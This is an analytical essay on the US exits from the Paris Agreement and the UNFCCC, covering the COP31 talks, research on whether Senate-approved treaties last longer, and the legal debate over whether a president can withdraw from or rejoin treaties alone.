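The formal withdrawal dates are a poor guide to when American behaviour changed. On 1 June 2017 Trump said the United States was ceasing all implementation of the Paris Agreement, although it would remain a party for more than three years. His order of January 2025 told officials to consider the withdrawal effective as soon as they gave notice, regardless of the notice period in Article 28.

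The two exits affected American diplomacy very differently. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* describes the first Trump administration as a constructive participant in UNFCCC proceedings. The second administration sent no official delegation to the annual climate conferences of 2025 or 2026, and in 2025 it failed to submit a mandatory report on greenhouse gas emissions. The United States was still a party to both the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement that year, so the notice period kept its legal duties in force without ensuring that it met them.

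The January 2025 order also ended American financial commitments under the UNFCCC and cancelled the government's international climate finance plan, a year before the exit from Paris took effect.

Domestic climate rules changed on a separate timetable from withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. During his first term Trump replaced or relaxed several of Obama's climate rules, and in September 2019, before giving notice of withdrawal, his administration revoked California's power to set stricter vehicle standards. In March 2025 he signed a resolution cancelling the EPA's rule for collecting a fee on methane from oil and gas facilities. Trump could have taken all these steps without leaving the agreement.

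According to the American Journal of International Law's *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, 25 governors from both parties restated their support for climate action after the federal government gave notice in 2019, and 19 states had adopted or were pursuing goals of entirely carbon-free or clean power. Foreign governments could still find partners among the states, although the Trump administration sued California over its carbon market with Quebec.

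The effect of leaving Paris on emissions is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) reports a trade model by Mario Larch and Joschka Wanner in which American non-participation reduces the agreement's global emissions cuts by 38%. But the model compares a United States that meets its target with one that follows its existing path, and membership did not guarantee that the country would meet its target. Even under Biden, who promised a cut of 50% to 52% by 2030, researchers expected the Inflation Reduction Act to bring emissions to only 43% to 48% below the 2005 level by 2035. The 38% is therefore an estimate of what meeting the American target would contribute, and only part of it can be attributed to leaving the agreement.

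### How other governments responded

No other country had left the Paris Agreement by April 2025, three months after Trump ordered the second US withdrawal. In November 2019 China and France jointly called the agreement "irreversible", Israel said it would not leave, and the European Commission said the United States could return.

Evidence about their targets is more mixed. A 2022 UN review found that 74% of the countries that had submitted new or updated targets had strengthened them, but the United States had returned by then. Another review, published in autumn 2024, described "stagnation" in the targets taken together. The second US exit cannot explain this, because the United States was still a member. In the eleven weeks after Trump's January 2025 order, 17 countries submitted new targets.

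Some researchers expected this steadiness, because each country sets its target according to its own interests and does not trade it for an American one. But the lack of other withdrawals is less impressive because countries have little reason to leave an agreement that does not legally require them to meet the targets they set themselves. A government that has lost interest can stay in and do less.

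COP31, which opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026, showed more clearly what is lost when the United States is absent. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge the conference less by its results than by who filled the gap the United States had left. American governors, members of Congress and former officials came in large numbers and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility", according to Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, but they had no seat in the negotiations. Jess Gasper Jr., the environment minister of the Marshall Islands, said his country looked to the United States for leadership but added that state and local decisions could make a major difference.

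COP31 ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, attributed this to a dispute over fossil fuels. Some countries insisted that the text mention a move away from them, while others threatened to veto any text that did. The head of China's delegation was disappointed but did not regard the outcome as a failure of the multilateral process (Reuters, *Countries react as COP31 climate talks collapse*, 2026).

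Several people at the conference thought American diplomacy might have helped. *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks* (Nuttall, 2026) reports their view that the United States under a "constructive president" could persuade China and Saudi Arabia in a way that Europe could not. In 2021 a surprise agreement between the United States and China had helped rescue the Glasgow conference. The American absence also contributed to a shortage of funding for poorer countries, as did Europe's decision to put defence spending first.

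That comparison assumes a president who wants an agreement. The conferences decide by consensus, so an American delegation under Trump could have obstructed a deal as easily as brokered one. Just Security suggests that many governments may be relieved that the current administration stays away. The failure in Antalya is therefore better evidence of what other countries lose from a change in American policy than from a formal American withdrawal.

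### Did the design invite reversal?

Defenders of the Paris approach point out that a treaty with binding targets had no realistic chance in the Senate, and that China and India would probably have refused to join one. The design allowed the United States to take part for four years before its first exit and for almost five after its return. American acceptance also helped Paris take effect quickly, and the agreement has continued without the United States. Unlike Kyoto, it calls for a target from every country and has a common system for tracking progress, which partly addresses Robert Byrd's complaint about developing countries.

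They also point out that returning is easy. *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements*, from NRDC, the environmental group that sued the EPA over CFCs in the 1980s, argues that a future president could use the same authority Biden did to rejoin Paris in 30 days. The pending exit from the UNFCCC adds a step, because only members of that treaty can belong to Paris.

The United States returned quickly the first time largely because Trump could not give notice of withdrawal on the day he announced it in 2017. If he had, the country would have left in June 2018 and stayed out for two years and eight months. The second absence will probably last at least three years, since the next president takes office in January 2029. The Competitive Enterprise Institute adds that a president who rejoins may find it hard to make a believable promise. In January 2026 the EPA was preparing to repeal its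 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which supports its power to regulate them. Without that finding, the Clean Air Act would no longer provide the domestic authority that Obama's legal case partly relied on.

Critics say the design made all this predictable. Wirth warned in August 2016 that a President Trump could abandon the American target without withdrawing, simply by saying, "The United States changed its mind." Groves thought an agreement with such large domestic consequences could not have lasting democratic legitimacy without a vote in Congress.

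They are right that the design made reversal easy. Trump needed no vote to leave, and he broke no legal duty by giving up the target. But this does not prove that a more binding agreement would have lasted. In 2025 the United States failed to submit an emissions report that was mandatory under the UNFCCC, a treaty the Senate had approved. Trump is now leaving the UNFCCC too. Bodansky notes that researchers have not established how much legal force affects what governments do.

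Other governments can expect an agreement of this kind to hold while presidents who support it are in office. If an opponent takes office, the United States will remain a member for at least another year, or up to four if it joined recently, but it may withdraw its funding and negotiators and drop related domestic policies within days.

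## Does Senate approval make a commitment last longer?

Critics of the Paris Agreement believed that a promise backed by two-thirds of the Senate would have been harder to abandon. Agreements that the Senate approves do last much longer, on average, than other American agreements. But Senate approval may not be the reason, because presidents and senators tend to use the treaty process for agreements that would probably last anyway.

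### Thirty years of agreements

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a 2019 paper by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, provides the main evidence. It compares the lifespans of 7,966 international agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. About 5% of them, roughly 400, were Article II treaties. The rest were executive agreements, including congressional-executive ones.

Every year the State Department publishes a list called *Treaties in Force*, and a companion guide records which agreements have dropped off since the previous edition. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list.

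By 2012 only a fifth of the agreements had ended, so a simple comparison of lifespans would be misleading. Those that had ended lasted 7.3 years on average, but that figure leaves out the most durable agreements, which were still in force and could last for an unknown number of years. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with many patients still alive. They use survival analysis, which estimates the risk of dying in each year among the patients who have lived that long. A patient still alive at the end counts in every year of the trial, and the researchers don't have to guess when that patient will die. Nyarko used the same method to estimate the risk that an agreement still in force would drop off the list in a given year.

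The study then compared treaties with similar executive agreements. It controlled for the president who signed the agreement, the partner country, 38 subject areas, the president's support in the Senate, and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress. In any given year, a treaty's risk of ending was roughly 70% lower than that of a comparable executive agreement.

According to Nyarko, a typical agreement from 1982 had a 50% chance of having ended by 2012 if it was an executive agreement and a 15% chance if it was a treaty. These figures somewhat overstate the gap because they are sums of annual risks, and an agreement can end only once. A risk of 1.67% a year adds up to 50% over 30 years, but the chance of ending within that time is only 39%. Survival curves in a draft of the study put the chances at about 40% and 14%, which is still a large difference.

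The result surprised some legal scholars. Oona Hathaway had argued in 2008 that treaties were the less reliable form of agreement, because a president could leave one more easily and Congress might never pass the law needed to carry it out.

Executive agreements that rest on presidential power alone do not explain why treaties last longer. Earlier research put them at 5% to 6% of all agreements, but the *Treaties in Force* list does not identify them. When Nyarko assumed that they were the shortest-lived agreements and removed up to a tenth of the total, treaties still lasted longer.

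Whether Congress votes on a finished executive agreement or the president negotiates it under existing law may matter more. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, points out that agreements Congress votes on may last about as long as treaties, while those negotiated under existing law tend to end sooner. The comparison is rough because there are few agreements of the first kind. If it holds, approval by ordinary majorities in both houses may be associated with durability as much as a two-thirds vote in the Senate is.

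### Signal or selection

One explanation for why treaties last longer, from the political scientist Lisa Martin, is that the Senate vote is hard to win. Persuading two-thirds of the senators takes time and concessions, and a president who expects to break the agreement has little reason to make that effort. Other governments can therefore take a treaty as evidence of serious intent.

If this is right, treaties should outlast executive agreements by the most when the Senate is hardest to persuade. In the draft of Nyarko's study, a treaty's annual risk of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's when the president was weak in the Senate, and about 31% when the president was strong. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats, so treaties were hard to pass throughout the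 period.

The alternative explanation is selection. Presidents may use treaties for arrangements that both countries already expect to keep for decades, such as extradition. Treaties made up 94% of extradition agreements but only 1% of defence agreements. Controlling for subject area reduces this problem, but a single subject can include both a permanent alliance and the plan for one joint project. If presidents send the alliance to the Senate and sign the project plan themselves, the treaty will last longer even if Senate approval has no effect.

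The two explanations can also work together. Nyarko compares the treaty to a child's "pinky promise", which is no harder to make than any other promise but is taken more seriously by children. If presidents use treaties only for long-term deals, other governments will learn to expect this, which will give presidents a reason to continue.

The signalling explanation depends on other governments caring which form the United States uses. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that they often do. According to Swaine, American senators demanded a treaty for both the SALT II arms agreement with the Soviet Union and the 2002 Moscow Treaty with Russia, which scholars had cited as cases where the other side insisted on one. The Philippines did want the US Senate to vote on an agreement about American bases, but Washington resisted, and the Philippine Senate rejected the agreement.

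A president's effort to win Senate approval is evidence of that president's commitment, but not of the commitment of a successor who made no such effort. This is a problem for anyone relying on an American promise beyond the next election. Votes from the other party are probably better evidence of what a successor will do, but that evidence also becomes less reliable over time. Several Republican senators supported the UNFCCC in 1992, but a Republican president is now withdrawing the country from it.

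### What the list counts as an end

An agreement can drop off the State Department's list because it has served its purpose. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not control for how long governments meant their agreements to last. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on sales of surplus American farm goods. Each new one adjusted the products and quantities. Nyarko's measure would count a series like this as several failures, even though the two governments cooperated throughout. Such food agreements make up a significant part of the executive agreements in Nyarko's study.

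A fixed term can also allow a deeper commitment. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement divided the export market among producing countries. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could agree because the deal would expire and they could renegotiate it. They did so three times, and by 1983 Brazil's share of the quota had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that the United States, by contrast, may accept a permanent treaty, such as the convention against racial discrimination, because it is vague and requires little change.

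Koremenos examined 76 agreements with American participation from a random sample of UN-registered treaties to see how common planned endings are. The executive agreements were far more likely than the Article II treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects in which conditions change unpredictably. Omitting planned duration could therefore have produced at least part of the result, but these findings don't show how much of the gap would remain if the study had controlled for it.

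Swaine adds that the list doesn't show why an agreement disappeared. The United States may have withdrawn, but the partner may also have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only a US withdrawal reflects badly on American reliability. The START I nuclear arms treaty, for example, counts as ended because it expired in 2009.

The list also includes agreements that governments have violated, or ignored for years. The UNFCCC, for example, remained in force for the United States in 2025 despite the missing emissions report.

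Nyarko answers the point about expiry dates by arguing that a government may insist on a short term because it doubts the other side. That is sometimes true, but as Swaine notes, the data cannot show how often, or which side the doubts concerned.

### Why the average may not apply to contested agreements

Most American agreements attract no political opposition. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump* (2019) describes almost all of them as practical arrangements, on matters such as archaeological protection and foreign treatment of Social Security payments. A president who wants to reverse a predecessor's policies is unlikely to start with these.

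The treaties that reach a vote are often just as obscure. In *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, Taylor (2019) recalls working as a lawyer for the Foreign Relations Committee after the Senate rejected the disability convention. The committee tried again with a resolution containing 13 reservations, understandings and declarations to meet opponents' objections, but could not find enough votes in the full Senate. It had more success with 17 narrow treaties, on subjects such as fisheries, maritime boundaries and extradition. Staff chose treaties that could pass unanimously and tried to keep outside groups from noticing them.

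The need for Senate approval makes treaties look durable, because it filters out many of the agreements that a later president would want to leave. It also makes executive agreements and non-binding commitments look fragile, because many of those agreements end up in these forms instead. The same Republican opposition that kept Paris and the Iran nuclear deal out of the treaty process later led Trump to abandon them. Since that opposition contributed to both the weak legal form and the early exit, we cannot tell from the exit how much the legal form mattered.

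Because of the dates it covers, Nyarko's study also misses presidents' withdrawals from four prominent Senate-approved treaties since 2001. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty dates from 1972, ten years before the first agreements in the study. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the UNFCCC were all still on the list in 2012, so they count as survivors.

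Research on withdrawals avoids confusing treaties that countries left with treaties that expired, but so far it has covered little about American legal forms. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identified over 4,800 withdrawals by all countries from treaties in the UN's archive between 1919 and 2019. Countries left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan were among the countries most prone to leave, though they are not known for being unreliable. Because their own standards had improved, some of them left old labour conventions that restricted women's work. Bang-Jensen also found that treaties were more likely to lose members if they were precise or gave powers to an outside body. This fits the argument that some treaties last because they require little of their members.

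Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found that countries were no more likely to leave organisations with stronger powers of enforcement. They counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries. By some calculations, about 90% of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the countries that did leave later returned. The main predictors of withdrawal were a country's disagreement with other members and its declining power, not nationalism or populism.

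These are also worldwide averages, and the United States has recently behaved unusually. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs, so even a president hostile to international commitments left most of the routine ones in place.

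### The treaties presidents left

The table compares the United States' best-known exits with two agreements from which it did not withdraw. The fourth column counts how often the presidency changed party while the United States was taking part, because a contested commitment is most at risk when that happens.

| Commitment | American legal form | US participation | Changes of party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
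| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | October 1972–June 2002 | 4 | Withdrawal by George W. Bush |
| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | June 1988–August 2019 | 4 | Withdrawal by Trump |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | January 2002–November 2020 | 2 | Withdrawal by Trump |
| UNFCCC | Article II treaty | March 1994–February 2027 | 5 | Withdrawal by Trump, pending |
| Montreal Protocol | Article II treaty | Since January 1989 | 6 | Still a party |
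| NAFTA (North American trade) | Congressional-executive agreement | January 1994–July 2020 | 3 | Replacement by a new agreement |
| Paris Agreement, first period | Executive agreement | November 2016–November 2020 | 1 | Withdrawal by Trump |
| Paris Agreement, second period | Executive agreement | February 2021–January 2026 | 1 | Withdrawal by Trump |
| Iran nuclear deal | Non-binding commitment | July 2015–May 2018 | 1 | Withdrawal by Trump |

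All five treaties outlasted at least one president from the opposite party to the president who brought them into force. The United States left the Iran deal, and left the Paris Agreement both times, under the first such president. We would expect this pattern if Senate approval protected a commitment. But these are famous cases, not a random sample, and Paris and the Iran deal were much more divisive from the start than the treaties.

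Senate approval did not keep the United States in arms treaties once a president decided that they no longer served American interests. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty 88–2 and the INF Treaty 93–5. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because it prevented the United States from building the missile defences he wanted. Trump left the INF Treaty after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, and he left the Open Skies Treaty after accusing Russia of restricting observation flights that the treaty guaranteed.

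NAFTA is the most informative case because it lasted 26 years without a two-thirds vote. The Senate passed its implementing law by 61–38 in 1993, five votes short of what a treaty would have needed. Trump came close to withdrawing in 2017, but farm groups, manufacturers and many Republicans objected, and he negotiated a replacement that kept much of the original.

Withdrawing from a treaty can damage relations with the countries that stay, which gives a president some reason to hesitate. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that the other members of a treaty ratify fewer agreements with a country after it leaves. Countries outside the treaty have less reason to react. On this account, the damage from leaving depends on who the other members are, not on how the American president obtained authority to join. International law treats an executive agreement and an Article II treaty as equally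 binding.

### Laws and industries

NAFTA's survival suggests that a commitment lasts when Congress has written it into American law and companies have organised their business around it. A president cannot repeal the law alone, and firms that have built factories to suit an agreement will lobby to keep it.

The ozone treaties fit this claim well, since they have the AIM Act and manufacturers that sell substitutes. The UNFCCC had no accompanying law capping emissions, and few American companies would lose sales because the country left. The arms treaties also lacked a large commercial constituency, and some defence contractors stood to gain from missile defence.

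However, the ozone treaties had Senate approval, a domestic law and industry support, so they cannot show which of the three kept the United States in. Industry investment does not always protect a policy, either. In July 2025 Congress voted to end many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits early, although firms had planned factories and power projects around them. Democrats had passed that act without Republican votes, and Republicans cut the credits without Democratic votes, whereas both parties had supported the AIM Act. A law may protect a commitment only if enough members of the party that later takes power still want it.

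A law can also keep an agreement in force without ensuring that the president respects it. In 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on Canada and Mexico while NAFTA's replacement remained in effect, so a list of agreements in force would not reflect the tariffs.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A better test would record why each agreement ended. It would count American withdrawals and serious violations, and exclude agreements that expired on schedule, were replaced, or ended because the partner left. It would also record each agreement's planned duration, the strength of opposition in Congress when the president signed it, any law passed to implement it, and the industries that gained or lost from it.

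The explanations make different predictions about such data:

- If Senate approval itself protects commitments, treaties should still survive changes of party more often than executive agreements with the same planned duration, level of opposition and domestic support.
- If selection explains the gap, it should shrink to almost nothing once the comparison takes account of planned duration and early opposition.
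- If laws and industries matter most, executive agreements that have them should outlast treaties that do not.

Agreements whose form the president did not freely choose would be especially useful to study, because they reduce the selection problem. Researchers could start with Swaine's examples of senators demanding a treaty and compare them with similar agreements on which the Senate made no such demand. They would still need to measure how controversial each deal was, since senators may insist on a treaty because a deal is important or because they hope to defeat it.

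Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States ended its support for an international agreement or organisation. Adding the domestic legal form of each commitment would show which kinds presidents abandon. Researchers would also need a matching set of commitments that presidents could have abandoned but kept, because a list of exits alone cannot show the risk of leaving. The number of contested treaties would still be small, since few have won 67 votes in recent decades.

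## Who can take the United States out of a treaty, and who can bring it back

The Senate approved the UNFCCC without recorded opposition. In February 2026, Donald Trump made the United States the first country to give notice of leaving it, and he did not ask Congress for permission. Most scholars of American foreign-relations law think he did not need it, and several think the next president could rejoin without a new Senate vote. If both groups are right, two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the country first joins a treaty, but after that each president can decide alone whether it remains a member.

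No court has settled who can take the United States out of a treaty or who can bring it back. The law on withdrawal is based on about a century of practice, but for rejoining there are mostly just legal arguments.

### From memorandum to notice

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every international organisation and agreement the United States belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the UNFCCC. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding". Sue Biniaz, a former State Department climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith pointed out in Just Security that this wording was not quite an order to leave the UNFCCC formally.

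The United Nations recorded the formal American notice seven weeks later, on 27 February 2026. Article 25 of the convention imposes the same two delays as the Paris Agreement, but the three-year bar on giving notice had expired long ago. Only the one-year notice period remained, so membership ends on 27 February 2027. Trump could revoke the notice before then. After that date the United States may attend meetings as an observer but cannot vote.

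Until then, every UN member state had belonged to the convention, as Michael Gerrard of Columbia University noted in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*.

### Can a president leave alone?

The Constitution has no rule for leaving treaties. Supporters of presidential power make a weaker claim, that a president may leave a treaty when Congress has said nothing about leaving, and a stronger one, that a president may leave even when Congress has passed a law against it. Trump needed only the weaker claim to leave the UNFCCC, because Congress had passed no law against leaving it.

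Presidents did not at first end treaties alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for most of the nineteenth century it authorised or instructed presidents to give notice of withdrawal. When Congress called for an end to a treaty with Britain on the Oregon Territory in 1846, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that the president had a duty to comply. The first president to act alone was William McKinley, who ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899. Ten years later the State Department's solicitor still considered joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method.

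Treaty withdrawals by the president alone became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and were the norm by the end of the twentieth century. Courts often give weight to long practice when the Constitution does not address a question, and the more recent practice favours the president.

Supporters of presidential power also argue from the Constitution's structure. Presidents speak for the country abroad, so they deliver the notice of withdrawal no matter who decides to withdraw. They can also dismiss, on their own, many senior officials whom the Senate has confirmed, and the clause on appointments comes directly after the one on treaties. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues on practical grounds that the United States must be able to leave treaties as other nations can, for example when the other side is breaking one.

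In 2018 the American Law Institute published the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary. Section 313 adopts the modest claim that a president may withdraw from a treaty if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of advice and consent nor an act of Congress prevents it. Biniaz and Galbraith call this the mainstream view and think the UNFCCC exit is consistent with it, although they also think the exit damages climate cooperation.

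The main dissenter is Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser. His *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement requires the same degree of legislative approval as joining it. Under this principle, Trump could withdraw from Paris on his own authority, because Barack Obama joined it that way, but leaving the UNFCCC would require approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate.

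Koh's side can point out that the Constitution lists treaties alongside federal statutes as "the supreme Law of the Land", and that no president can repeal a statute. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1801 that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty. The other side replies that treaties differ from statutes because Congress can pass a law over a president's veto, but the Senate cannot make a president ratify a treaty.

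A strict mirror rule could also keep the country in a treaty that its partner was violating. Even if an ordinary law were enough to approve an exit, 41 senators could block it by refusing to end debate. *Presidential Power to Exit Treaties* (Murphy and Swaine, 2024) treats mirroring as a good aspiration for cooperation between the branches but not as a rule that courts could enforce. Other lawyers argue in *Just Security* that the president's power to leave depends on the agreement and on what Congress has done about it.

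Koh's reading of the early history is the stronger one, but a court seems unlikely to adopt his rule after so many presidents have ignored it. The UNFCCC exit is probably lawful under the rules most American lawyers now accept.

### What Goldwater and Kucinich left open

Supporters of presidential power often cite *Goldwater v. Carter*, the only case on treaty withdrawal to reach the Supreme Court. When Jimmy Carter announced the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan so he could recognise the government in Beijing, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled against Carter and an appeals court ruled for him. In 1979 the Supreme Court, without a majority opinion, set aside the appeals court's decision and ordered the case dismissed.

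Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. They said that the Constitution provides no standard for judging an exit and that different treaties might call for different procedures. Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote for dismissal but disagreed with that reasoning. He considered the case premature because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. The Court therefore never ruled on whether Carter had the power to leave the treaty.

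*Kucinich v. Bush* did not settle the question either. Dennis Kucinich and 30 other members of Congress sued over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2002 a district court dismissed the case because it raised a political question and because the members lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the personal and specific injury required to sue in federal court.

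Anyone challenging the UNFCCC exit in court would first have to establish standing. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called the exit "lawless" and said in January 2026 that it was considering a lawsuit, but no suit over the withdrawal itself had been reported by early December. Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, asked several scholars who might succeed. Koh suggested that members of Congress could argue that Trump had nullified a legislative vote. He said private plaintiffs would find it harder because climate change harms everyone and a court would look for an unusual injury. A state could point to flood damage, but it would struggle to trace that damage to the exit because the convention requires no particular cut in emissions. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, guessed that a court would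 either call the matter a political question or side with Trump.

The exit from the UNFCCC has come up in other lawsuits. In May 2025 the Justice Department sued Vermont and New York over laws that charge fossil-fuel companies for climate damage. One of its arguments was that Vermont's law interfered with American participation in the UNFCCC. Westrate, in *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations*, thinks that leaving the convention destroyed this argument. Clark (2026), in *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law*, reports that the department says leaving strengthened its case. Judges can decide these suits without ruling on whether Trump had the power to leave.

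### What Congress can attempt

Powell's opinion implies that Congress would be in a stronger position if it acted formally. Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in a case about Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills supports this. Jackson thought presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, at its "lowest ebb" when Congress had forbidden it, and in a "zone of twilight" when Congress had been silent. Nevitt and Patel place the UNFCCC exit in that zone, since Congress had funded several of the convention's programmes but had never legislated against leaving.

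The Senate could first try to restrict withdrawal when it approves a treaty, by adding a condition to its resolution of advice and consent that no president may withdraw without another vote. A president who ratified the treaty would have accepted that condition, so a successor would find it awkward to call it an intrusion. However, the appeals court in *Goldwater* expressly declined to say whether the Senate can reserve such a role for itself. The Senate put no limit on withdrawal in the 1992 resolution, and it can no longer add one to treaties already in force. Congress did something similar by statute for the World Health Organization, in the law that authorised American membership, which allows withdrawal only after a year's notice and full payment of that year's dues.

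Congress can also require advance warning of a withdrawal. In December 2019 it passed a law requiring the administration to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. Trump signed it but stated that he considered the provision constitutionally doubtful. His administration gave the other members notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020, the same day it told Congress.

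If Trump had waited the four months, he could not have given notice until 19 September, and the treaty's six-month notice period would have run until March 2021, so Joe Biden would have taken office in time to revoke the notice. Instead, the United States left in November 2020, two months before the inauguration.

The Justice Department defended this in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The opinion argues that the power to leave treaties belongs exclusively to the president, so the waiting period was unconstitutional. This was apparently the first time the executive branch had publicly made so strong a claim. The office's 2018 opinion on the North American Free Trade Agreement had relied partly on Congress having "imposed no limits" on withdrawal, according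 to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*. Courts and Congress do not have to follow such opinions, but executive branch officials generally do. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress as a whole took no formal action.

In 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance, without the support of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also bars spending on an unapproved exit and requires 180 days' notice. It appears to be the first American statute to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty.

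A president who defied the NATO law would face a less predictable court than Carter did. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could decide whether Congress may tell the State Department how to record births in Jerusalem on passports, because courts ordinarily judge whether statutes are constitutional. When the dispute returned in 2015, the president won because the Court held that only the president can recognise foreign governments, though it stressed that the ruling was narrow. Lawyers for a president leaving NATO would argue that withdrawal is like recognition, and their opponents would answer that the Constitution gives the Senate a role in making treaties but none in recognising governments.

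The plaintiff would still need standing. An early Senate version of the NATO law set out how either house could authorise a lawsuit, which would have improved the chances of a suit, but negotiators dropped that provision. A court order would also have limited effect. It might keep the United States in NATO on paper, but judges are unlikely to order a president to defend an ally. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that few scholars have considered what happens when a president disobeys such a law.

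The new Congress meets in January 2027, less than eight weeks before the US exit from the UNFCCC takes effect. A bill to stop the exit would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In the Senate, an override would take 11 Republican votes, the same number a new treaty would need.

Congress can preserve some of a treaty's substance after the United States leaves it. After Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for American arms sales to the island.

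### Does the 1992 vote still count?

A future president who wants to rejoin the UNFCCC could ask the Senate for another two-thirds vote. That would be the safest course legally but probably the hardest politically. *Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020) argues that a second vote is unnecessary because the Senate's original consent remains in force after a president withdraws. Biniaz had sketched the same idea in 2017, with the UNFCCC in mind.

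The argument begins with the text of Senate resolutions, which usually approve ratification without setting an expiry date or limiting a president to ratifying once. Presidents already rely on old resolutions. Richard Nixon ratified the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1972, seven years after the Senate approved it in 1965. Presidents have also rejoined the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, without asking for new legislation, although the country first joined both under acts of Congress. Galbraith also says that if presidents can withdraw from a treaty on their own but cannot rejoin it on their own, one president can undo a decision that required two-thirds of the Senate.

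Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department arms-control official, rejects Galbraith's theory. In *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (2021), he argues that the Senate's consent allows a president to ratify a treaty only once. He warns that under Galbraith's theory, a president could revive the 1955 resolution approving the defence treaty with Taiwan and commit the country to fight China without asking today's senators. The theory might also let a president reappoint a former cabinet secretary without a new confirmation, he argues, because the Senate's approval of a nominee has no expiry date either.

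Galbraith (2021), in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*, answers that the Constitution requires a president to "nominate" officials before appointing them, so each nomination needs its own vote. A president could revive the Taiwan treaty only if international law allowed it, and a later act of Congress might already have displaced the Senate's consent. Galbraith considers a president's power to leave nearly every treaty much more dangerous than a power to return to the few that earlier presidents left.

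The precedents do not settle this. Nixon's long wait shows that unused consent can survive for years, but the consent to the UNFCCC has already been used. UNESCO and the labour organisation are closer precedents because presidents did rejoin them, but those presidents relied on statutes, which normally stay in force until Congress repeals them. No president has yet rejoined an Article II treaty by relying on the Senate's original consent, and Biden never tried to do so with Open Skies. Galbraith's argument about balance is stronger. It is odd to read the Constitution as letting a president withdraw from a treaty without the Senate but not rejoin it without the Senate.

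Opponents in Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that cancels the 1992 consent. Galbraith accepts that two-thirds of the Senate could also do so by changing its resolution. Neither is likely before 2029 with Democrats in control of the Senate.

Other routes back have their own problems:

- **An ordinary law.** Congress could authorise the president to rejoin, as it authorised Nixon to approve the SALT I arms agreement in 1972. Supporters would still need enough votes to end debate in the Senate, and senators guard their role in treaties. In 1997 the House passed a bill to approve changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but the Senate ignored it and held its own two-thirds vote.
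- **Presidential power alone.** A president could rejoin the UNFCCC by executive agreement, as Obama joined Paris. Galbraith expects that recasting a former treaty in this way would worry State Department lawyers and anger Congress.
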